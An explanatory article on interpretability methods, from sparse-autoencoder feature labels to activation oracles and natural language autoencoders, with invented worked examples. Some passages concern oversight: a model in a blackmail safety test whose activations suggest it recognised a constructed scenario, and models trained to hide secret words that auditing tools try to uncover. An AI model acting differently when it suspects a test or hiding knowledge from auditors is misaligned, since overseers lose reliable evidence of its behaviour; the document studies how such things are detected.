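# Should Explanations of Neural Network Internals Be Written in Words?

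## What is explained, and the forms an explanation can take

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. Nobody writes that procedure in advance. Developers set up a training process that adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the output fits the training data. Researchers can then read and change any of those numbers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it a paradox that researchers have complete knowledge of the parts but do not readily understand the whole.

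Researchers usually describe what they find inside a network in English, with either a short label or a paragraph. Others use formal patterns, sets of examples, programs, causal diagrams, or a second network that predicts what the first will do. The choice matters in practice, since Anthropic consulted English descriptions of internal states when it audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions came from a model that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

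### Layers, activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The next layer takes these activations as input, and the model uses the last layer's activations to compute probabilities for the next token. Most language models process text from left to right, so a token's activation can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones.

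Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from other tokens and a feed-forward step transforms the result. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate numbers in the feed-forward step. A neuron fires when its value is positive.

Explaining a network one neuron at a time, the obvious approach, proved difficult because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Under the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons in overlapping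 patterns.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

If properties are spread out in this way, researchers should look for directions in the space of activations. A feature is a direction that they treat as standing for one property of the input or of the model's state. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out the two assumptions behind this: properties combine by adding their directions, and a more intense property contributes a longer vector in its direction.

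Suppose an activation has only three numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands). Let the feature for politics be the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the feature for colour words be (0, 0.6, 0.8). At the word "Green" in an election report, politics is present at strength 5 and colour at strength 10. The activation is then

5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 6, 8) = (3, 10, 8).

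The 10 in the middle is the sum of 4 from politics and 6 from colour, but nobody could tell that from the 10 alone. Someone who knows the two directions can work out both strengths. The first number gives politics a strength of 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5, the last gives colour a strength of 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10, and the middle number confirms both.

Researchers don't know the directions or strengths in a real network, so they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find them. An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder holds a dictionary with one direction per feature, and rebuilds the activation by adding the directions together at the listed strengths. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once. Without the penalty the answer would be arbitrary, because the dictionary holds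 more directions than the activation has numbers. For example, five directions in general position can be combined in infinitely many ways to make (3, 10, 8), and the penalty favours a combination that uses only two. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with 24,576 features each for the small language model GPT-2.

The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some models represent some concepts in ways other than as directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in the training rewards readability. Each feature comes out as a numbered direction with no name. To name it, a researcher typically collects the passages on which it fires most strongly and asks a person or a language model what they have in common. The answer is a hypothesis,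 but Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions. They want a description to cover both what makes a component fire and what happens in the network afterwards.

Some researchers question whether explanations need to go through features. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for that early image model. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that single neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. If this holds up, researchers can often describe neurons directly, without an autoencoder, though they would still have to choose a form for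 the description.

### Words rather than what, and for whom

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to do. A crude account may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model's behaviour, while someone who must guarantee the behaviour of a safety-critical system needs a much finer one. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that somebody also has to choose the measure of precision.

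In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) match each kind of reader with the output they can use. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs analysis at the level of individual data points and a method for changing the model. An engineer debugging an application needs an explanation of its errors, and a clinician needs reasons tied to clinical features. An end user deciding whether to override an answer needs only a rationale in everyday terms. Auditors and policymakers need summaries of the whole system.

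Whether explanations should be written in words depends on the alternative (a program, say, or examples), the reader, and the decision the reader has to make. In AI safety, the reader is often an overseer, the person or AI system that must decide whether to trust, correct, restrict or stop a model.

Two large interpretability teams have recently reorganised their work around such decisions. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, away from completely decomposing networks and towards monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not verbalise, finding the root causes of incidents, and explaining those causes clearly to the public. Automatic monitors and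 the public are very different audiences, and there is no obvious reason for one format to suit both.

### One invented feature in seven forms

The feature in this example and any numbers given for it are invented. It fires on colour words only when they name political parties, so it fires on "green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" (both phrases come from Boggust and colleagues). When it fires, words such as "voters" and "candidate" become more likely in the text that follows.

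As a label, the finding is: *colour words that name political parties*.

As free text, it might run:

> The feature activates on colour words used in the name of a political party, such as "Green" in "Green Party". It does not activate when the same words describe how something looks, even in a political setting, as with a senator's red tie. It activates most strongly in election reports. When it is active, words such as "voters" and "candidate" become more likely.

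As a formal pattern, in the notation of Boggust and colleagues, it is:

`@{:context political party names:}([:field color:])`

Here `field` matches any member of a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red", "blue" and other colors. The `context` part restricts where a match counts. The paper's version of this example uses `symbol` instead of `field`. This looks like a mistake, because the paper defines `symbol` as matching an exact string, which here would be only the word "color".

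As examples, the finding is six snippets, each with the feature's strength at the colour word:

- "After the election the **Green** Party held eleven seats." (9)
- "The coalition lost its majority when the **Red** Party walked out." (8)
- "Two deputies resigned and founded the **Blue** Party." (6)
- "She packed a **green** apple for lunch." (0)
- "The senator wore a **red** tie to the debate." (0)
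- "After the election they painted the hall **blue**." (0)

As a program, it takes five lines:

```
COLOURS = {"Green", "Red", "Blue", "Orange", "Purple"}
CUES = {"election", "coalition", "votes", "seats", "turnout"}
def fires(word, earlier_words):
    cue_seen = len(CUES & set(earlier_words)) > 0
    return word in COLOURS and cue_seen
```

As a causal graph, it has three nodes:

`colour word in a party's name → party-colour feature → "voters", "candidate" more likely`

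Each arrow is a claim about intervention: change what stands on the left, and what stands on the right will change too.

The last form is a predictor, a second model trained to forecast the first model's behavior. It returns a probability without giving reasons. For example, a user submits the sentence "Turnout was low, but the Purple Party doubled its share" and asks whether the feature will fire at "Purple". The predictor returns 0.96. When the user asks what would happen without the opening words about turnout, it returns 0.31.

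### Three yardsticks

Preservation is how much of the original someone could recover from the explanation alone. For whole activations, researchers often score it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The six snippets preserve the difference between a 9 and a 6, which the label drops. The program loses the Blue Party example, returning "no" because none of the program's five cue words comes earlier in that sentence.

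An explanation is faithful when it is true of the computation the model performs, and not merely plausible to a reader. Matching the model's behaviour is a weaker condition, since two procedures can reach the same outputs by different routes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask that the intermediate steps of an explanation match those of the model. A simplified version of the program might test only for a colour word followed by "Party". On ordinary news text it would be right almost every time, but the model processes "Green" before "Party" arrives, so it cannot be running this test. The test would also give the wrong answer to the predictor's second question, because deleting the words about turnout lowers the feature's activation but doesn't change the test's result.

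The last criterion is whether a reader can act on the explanation. Orgad and colleagues count an action only if a person would not have taken it without the finding and it serves a goal outside interpretability. They grade each finding by how precisely it specifies the action and how well that action has been tested. An engineer who suspects that a chatbot treats supporters of the Green Party differently needs only the label to pick this feature out of thousands and try switching it off.

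A form of explanation can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. The raw activation (3, 10, 8) is complete and accurate, but a human reader can't use it. An archivist could use the simplified program to pull party names out of old newspapers, even though it doesn't accurately describe the model.

A text can also preserve a lot of information without telling the reader much. In one experiment in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a model wrote a text based on the activations at 12 consecutive positions, and a second model had to rebuild the last activation from that text. On average, the text contained 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the source document, compared with 2.8 in the standard version. Another model, trained to rebuild activations from the last 12 tokens of the document without any description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with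 about 0.8 for the full method. The researchers did not think the copying was doing much harm so far, judging by their other tests. Still, a text that only repeated "After the election the Green" would help a model rebuild the activation without helping a person understand the feature.

Šekrst and Geld emphasise the difference between preservation and faithfulness. Their argument applies to the invented feature if someone says it "fires on colour words in party names, because the model is working out how the user votes." The first half of that description is true and is enough to identify the feature, but the second half is false. A model that rebuilds the activation from the description can succeed using the first half alone, so a high score is no evidence for the second. They acknowledge that this case is idealised, since in practice any added wording shifts the reconstruction somewhat.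 The score then depends on whether the shift brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, and only indirectly on whether the wording is true. A better test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model's guesses about the user's vote change, as they should if the model uses the feature to work out that vote.

A description can mislead users even when it is accurate about when a feature fires. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of GPT-2 features and asked them to write phrases that would activate each one, plus a near miss that would not. One feature responded to variants of the phrase "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant read this as a condition for firing and wrote a near miss that only mentioned "expected to" without anticipating anything, but the feature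 fired strongly on it.

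## The case for short labels in plain English

Anyone who reads English can understand the label *colour words that name political parties*. A researcher with a million such labels can search them for a word, count the matches, and compare the count with another model's. Language models also write these labels cheaply, at $200 per million features according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024).

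In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues used searchable labels to check a privacy measure. Some researchers blur the faces in training photographs so that image models learn less about individual people. Hernandez and colleagues labelled neurons in 12 models trained on blurred photographs and the same neurons in models trained on the originals. They searched for labels containing "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth" and inspected the matches by hand. Blurring had reduced the number of face neurons from 213 to 142. Several of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. Without labels, somebody would have had to look through the images for every neuron.

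They also used labels to repair a model. They trained it on photographs of ten kinds of object, with the correct name written in the corner of half the photographs, and then tested it on photographs with a random name there. The model relied on the writing, and its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on test images without the random names. Of the 1,024 neurons they examined, 300 had labels that mentioned text, words or letters. Switching off 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When they chose neurons using the same ranking but ignored the labels, accuracy rose by less than one point.

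### From fixed lists to open descriptions

Earlier methods for labelling neurons in image models chose from a fixed list of concepts. Network Dissection (2017) compared the image regions that activated a neuron with the regions that showed each concept on the list, such as grass, and labelled the neuron with the concept that matched best. It had no good label for a neuron that responded to splashes of water, because the list had no entry for splashes.

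Hernandez and colleagues replaced the list with open-ended descriptions, in a method called MILAN. For about 20,000 neurons, they asked three people each to describe what the most activating images had in common, and they trained a captioning model on the answers. MILAN looks for the description *d* that maximises

log p(*d* | *E*) − log p(*d*)

where *E* is the 15 images that activate the neuron most, p(*d* | *E*) is the probability that a person would describe those images as *d*, and p(*d*) is the probability that a person would use *d* for any neuron at all. The second term penalises generic descriptions. Suppose people would say "text" for these images with probability 0.2 and for any neuron with probability 0.1, a ratio of 2. If the figures for "text on screens" are 0.15 and 0.005, the ratio is 30, and the more specific label wins. (In practice they gave the second term a fifth of its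 full weight, because the full formula produced clumsy phrases.)

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) extended open-ended labels to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. A year later, Paulo and colleagues applied the approach to SAE features, and the labels scored well above those for neurons. By then, labels from the best language models scored about as well as those written by a person.

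### How a machine writes and scores a label

First, researchers collect text that activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues ran their models on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never fired, so there was no text to base their labels on.

Next, an explainer model writes the label. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and was asked to describe the pattern concisely. The label depends on which excerpts the explainer sees. Given only the excerpts where one feature was most active, it wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Given excerpts with all levels of activity, it wrote one that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the label's accuracy on a test called detection rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature about food,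 however, the strongest excerpts led to a label that scored 0.89, while excerpts of all strengths led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

Finally, a scorer model tests the label on new excerpts. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated. In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, it reads excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In "After the election the Green Party held eleven seats", the right answer is yes if "Green" is marked and no if "held" is marked.

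In Paulo and colleagues' main tests, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, where guessing scores about 0.5. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. At their prices, fuzzing a million features costs about $6,800, while simulating them one token at a time costs $187,000. Even with fuzzing, checking the labels costs over 30 times as much as writing them.

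A label can score well on one test and poorly on another. One label, which included the phrase "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but it could not identify which excerpts would activate the feature.

### A label that is too broad and one that is too narrow

Suppose a researcher uses ten snippets to test two labels for the invented party-colour feature, "colour words" and "'Green' in 'Green Party'".

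| Snippet | Does the feature fire? | Does "colour words" fit? | Does "'Green' in 'Green Party'" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The **Green** Party won two seats. | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. A **Green** Party candidate withdrew. | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Voters deserted the **Red** Party. | yes | yes | no |
| 4. The **Blue** Party lost its leader. | yes | yes | no |
| 5. The **Orange** Party joined the coalition. | yes | yes | no |
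| 6. He painted the fence **green**. | no | yes | no |
| 7. Her **red** coat hung by the door. | no | yes | no |
| 8. The sky turned **orange** at dusk. | no | yes | no |
| 9. The **Labour** Party met in Leeds. | no | no | no |
| 10. The train left at **noon**. | no | no | no |

Precision is the share of snippets fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of snippets activating the feature that fit the label. "Colour words" fits eight snippets, including all five that activate the feature, so its precision is 5/8 = 0.625 and its recall is 5/5 = 1. The narrow label fits only two snippets, both of which activate the feature, so its precision is 2/2 = 1 and its recall is 2/5 = 0.4.

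Detection scores often combine both kinds of error by averaging the accuracy on snippets that activate the feature with the accuracy on the rest. Here the broad label gets (5/5 + 2/5)/2 = 0.7 and the narrow one gets (2/5 + 5/5)/2 = 0.7, so the score doesn't show which label should be narrowed and which should be broadened.

The result also depends on which inactive snippets the researcher picks. If random sentences without colour words replaced snippets 6 to 8, the broad label would score perfectly. Random text contains few near misses, so researchers have to look for them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to test each label on excerpts where a similar feature fires but the labelled one doesn't.

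### What a high score is worth

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured precision and recall for the best of the GPT-4 labels. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they generated sentences containing words that fit the label and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64, meaning about a third of the labels' positive predictions were wrong, and average recall was 0.50. The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. Labels assigned to random neurons scored zero, so the real labels carried some information. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

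These labels had scored well because the original test used only ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5, but the test reveals the mistake only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 1% of excerpts contain it, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

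They also found it hard to say which words some labels cover. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". For example, "pizza and related food items" might or might not include other Italian dishes. Boggust and colleagues designed their formal patterns partly to avoid this vagueness.

Later scoring methods have a different weakness. In fuzzing, a language model reads a label and judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt fit it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public database of features and their labels. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in excerpts where the right answer was no and 1.9 where it was yes. A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks, given the number in the "no" excerpts, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read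 the label. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a label is good. However, Chen did not find that the language models were using this shortcut, and removing it did not change the results of the one scorer retested. In a cleaner simulation test on 49 features, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled.

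Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, worry more broadly about language models both writing and grading the labels. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single Gemini model still does both. In *Massive Activations*, two models from different companies test each other's labels. Kim and colleagues' tool instead shows a researcher labels from three explainers, with their scores, and the researcher sorts a small sample of features by what went wrong. A better label is possible if the explainers missed a shared word ending or topic, but the feature may also fire on unrelated things, in which case no label would help. A classifier then extends these judgments to the other features, in their case study across a set of 16,384.

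Another approach is to improve the label before scoring it. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automated more of this process. Their agent proposes competing labels and writes prompts to test them over several rounds. The resulting labels are better than those written in one attempt.

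### Labels for what a feature does

A label can describe exactly when a neuron fires without indicating what effect the neuron has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the GPT-4 labels identified neurons that the model used. Suppose some neurons encode the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a researcher replaces their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. The team made swaps like this in tasks such as converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capital cities. Neurons chosen by their labels affected the answers about as much as neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger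 effects, so the model did have neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to them. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so part of the problem may be that one neuron is too small a unit to label.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, responded by basing labels on a feature's effect. One of their methods multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn activations into word scores, which shows the words the feature promotes. The other turns the feature up and records which words become more likely. An explainer then writes a label from these words. One feature they studied fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war. Neither pattern explains much alone, but together they suggest phrases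 such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test such a label, they turned the feature up while the model wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which text matched the label. Labels based on effects usually did better on this test, and labels based on activating text did better at predicting when a feature fires, often by wide margins. Explainers that received both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

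The new methods also work on features that the standard pipeline has to skip. The researchers took 1,850 features with no known activating text, used the words those features promote to write prompts, and activated 576 of them. But the methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for a feature that tracks, for example, a token's position in the text.

### Several meanings, one label

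Critics also object that one label can hide several meanings. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, re-examined a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had called possibly monosemantic, meaning it might respond to only one thing. They found it responded to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences, and to the words "a" and "an".

PRISM gives each neuron five labels. It collects 1,000 excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and uses a language model to label each group. To score a label, another model writes text that fits it, and the researchers calculate how often the neuron responds more strongly to that text than to ordinary text, where 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single GPT-4 label.

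Taking the best of five attempts inflates a score, and even labels borrowed from other neurons reached 0.65 this way. The improvement beyond that looks real. But the average PRISM label scored only 0.65, so someone who reads all five without checking their scores will read several poor ones. PRISM also did little for SAE features, where the best of five scored 0.57 on one set and 0.54 on another.

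Conversely, many features can share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand. They had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. It helps someone find every feature to do with plurals, but not pick out a particular one to switch off. Detection scores don't reveal this problem, because they test each feature separately. McCann proposes asking the scorer to distinguish text that activates one feature from text that activates a close neighbour. "Plural nouns" would score about 0.5 on this test whenever it fits both features equally well. With the suggested settings, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as detection.

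## The case for free-text descriptions of activations

A free-text description covers a whole activation at one position in one text, whereas a label describes one neuron or feature wherever it fires. The description can therefore express a combination of ideas that nobody anticipated. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer but did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a description of one of its activations during the test included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That idea is unlikely to be on a list of concepts drawn up in advance.

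A sentence can also state how concepts relate. Suppose an SAE finds strong features for users, Russian and first languages in an activation. The activation may represent an inference that the user is a native Russian speaker, or a question from the user about which language most Russians learn first. The labels fit both cases, but a sentence can state which one applies.

Descriptions written in sentences need little further interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method of that name, says that the output of earlier tools is so complex that trained researchers have to interpret it. Other language models can also read the descriptions, so an auditor with thousands of them can have a model search, sort or summarise them.

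Descriptions can reveal knowledge that a model has but fails to report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of essay writers. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text itself. The advantage may not extend to stronger models, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

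### Patching an activation into a prompt

The first methods used language models to translate activations into words without training them to do so. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs a model on a source text and saves the activation at one token and one layer. It then runs the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's activation with the saved one, and lets the model continue writing. The second prompt determines what kind of information the model produces. If the prompt lists several names, each followed by a short description, and ends with the placeholder, the model will describe whatever the saved activation represents.

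They tried this on the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", one layer at a time. Given activations from the first three layers, the model described a country, first as part of the United Kingdom and then as part of Europe, so it had apparently processed only "Wales". From layer 4, it described a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort, and from layer 5, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. From layer 6, it named Diana and gave her birth and death years.

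The usual alternative at the time was a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property off an activation. A probe can only choose among the answers in its training data, while a patched model can write anything. Patching was significantly more accurate than probes on six of 12 tasks. It named a company's chief executive correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. However, the comparison gave patching an advantage, because half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe, and patching got credit if the answer appeared with any choice of insertion layer.

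Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at the same time. They insert the activation into a request to repeat or summarise the previous message. They noticed that the model often carries on writing after it has used up what the activation contains, so they score each word by

p(word | request, earlier words, activation) − p(word | request, earlier words).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If "Everest" has probability 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, it scores 0.89 and probably comes from the activation. If "attraction" has probability 0.75 with the activation and 0.72 without it, it scores 0.03, because almost any text that reaches "popular tourist" continues that way. In a test on text-based games, SelfIE did about as well as a probe trained on 100 examples at picking the true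 state of an object from two options.

A high score does not prove that a fact was in the activation, because the layers after the insertion can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. For example, the activation from layer 6 might contain just enough to identify Diana, and the later layers might supply her dates.

### Training a model to answer questions

Patching is also brittle because a model's early layers normally receive representations of words, and an activation from a middle layer looks quite different. In *LatentQA* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt therefore trained a copy of the model to read such activations. This required activations with known descriptions, which nobody had, so they created situations in which they knew the correct description.

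For example, the researchers tell the model to imagine it is a pirate and ask what colour the sky is, and it replies "It be blue, matey". A separate language model writes questions and answers about the exchange, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The copy, called the decoder, receives the activations and one of these questions, and learns to give the answer. The researchers often withhold the activations of the pirate instruction, since the decoder could read the word "pirate" from them. Attention carries information about the instruction into the activations of the question about the sky, so the decoder can learn to find it there. The full dataset has 16,732 examples.

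In one test, a model had secret instructions to play one of 25 scientists in a conversation, and the decoder saw only activations from the user's side. The decoder beat SelfIE by 77.3 percentage points and GPT-4, which read the whole conversation, by 18.7. In one conversation, the model was playing Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker. GPT-4 could not tell whether the model was playing Shannon or Alan Turing, but the decoder gave more precise information about Shannon.

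A decoder trained on a narrow set of questions might not be able to answer others, a limitation noted in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training by combining Pan and colleagues' data with seven sets of yes-or-no questions about texts and a task that asks the oracle for up to 20 tokens before or after the given activations. The last task can use any text because it needs no labels, and it supplied about 600,000 of the million training examples. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end processor.

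An oracle's prompt contains placeholders for the activations and an ordinary question. At each placeholder, the oracle computes

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where *h* is the placeholder's own activation at an early layer, *v* is the activation to be explained, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If *h* is (0, 3, 4), with length 5, and *v* is (6, 0, 8), with length 10, the result is (0, 3, 4) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 3, 8). The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of any length. A researcher can also insert an SAE feature, or the difference between two models' activations on the same text.

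Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When asked for the word, the oracles were right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such auditing tasks, the oracles equalled or beat every other method. They had not been trained on activations from models with secrets.

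An independent test was much less favourable. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, judged 49.4% of an oracle's answers about reasoning problems to be vague or generic. They also suspected that many correct answers came from text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby words and answers from those. To check, they gave a model maths problems, some complete and some missing a necessary number, and collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in its reasoning on both, so the words alone could not reveal which version the model was working on. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information. It did better when the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, detecting this before the text visibly changed.

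In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the training questions. Pan and colleagues' questions often concern details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, which encourages guessing. Bauer and colleagues instead split a model's written reasoning in two, give the oracle activations from the first part, and ask about the second. They choose questions that are hard to answer from the words of the first part. Together with other changes, such as reading five layers at once, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They call the gain in capability marginal, but find the new oracles less vague and better at following instructions.

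### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles learn to answer questions from examples with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need such examples because it scores a description on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed something similar in 2023. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method for Anthropic's largest models, and credit Chalnev with independently developing a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. "Cycle-consistent" refers to a check on translation, in which a text translated into another language and back should end up close to the original.

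The first half of an NLA is the verbalizer, a language model with the same architecture as the model under study. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector in four or five short snippets, with the activation inserted in place of one token. The second half is the reconstructor, another copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. The reconstructor takes the description as input, and a final learned step converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

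Untrained copies don't work because the verbalizer, which has never received a mid-layer activation as input, writes nonsense. Training begins with a warm start, in which the researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points, save the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to write about each text. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. One text about a Korean political purge in 1519 broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude noted the formal historical style and the move to the next day's cabinet meeting, and predicted that the text would first have to complete the name "Joseon".

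The main training then needs no summaries. It minimises the loss

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where *h* is the original activation scaled to length 1, *z* is a description sampled from the verbalizer, R(*z*) is the reconstructor's guess, and E is the average over activations and descriptions.

Suppose *h* is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the verbalizer writes two descriptions of it. The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6, 0) from the first, so the squared distance from *h* is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. It produces (0, 1, 0) from the second, so the squared distance is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) defines the loss as one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For vectors of length 1, this is half the squared distance, here 0.04 and 0.20, so it ranks the descriptions the same way.

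The reconstructor learns from these errors by ordinary regression, adjusting its parameters so that each description leads to a vector closer to (0.6, 0.8, 0). The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with the negative of the error as its reward, because choosing a word is a discrete step and the error can't propagate back through it. In the open-model version, training compares the error of each description with the average for several descriptions of the same activation, which is 0.24 here. The first description's error is below average, so its words become more likely, while the second's is above average, so its words become less likely.

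Training also penalizes the verbalizer based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In this kind of training, the penalty normally keeps a model's word choices close to those of an earlier version of itself. The reconstructions typically have an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The original NLAs read one activation from one layer. Some information, including the secret words that several models were trained to hide, is easier to find in other layers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a version that reads 28 layers, plus a weighted mixture of activations from earlier in the text.

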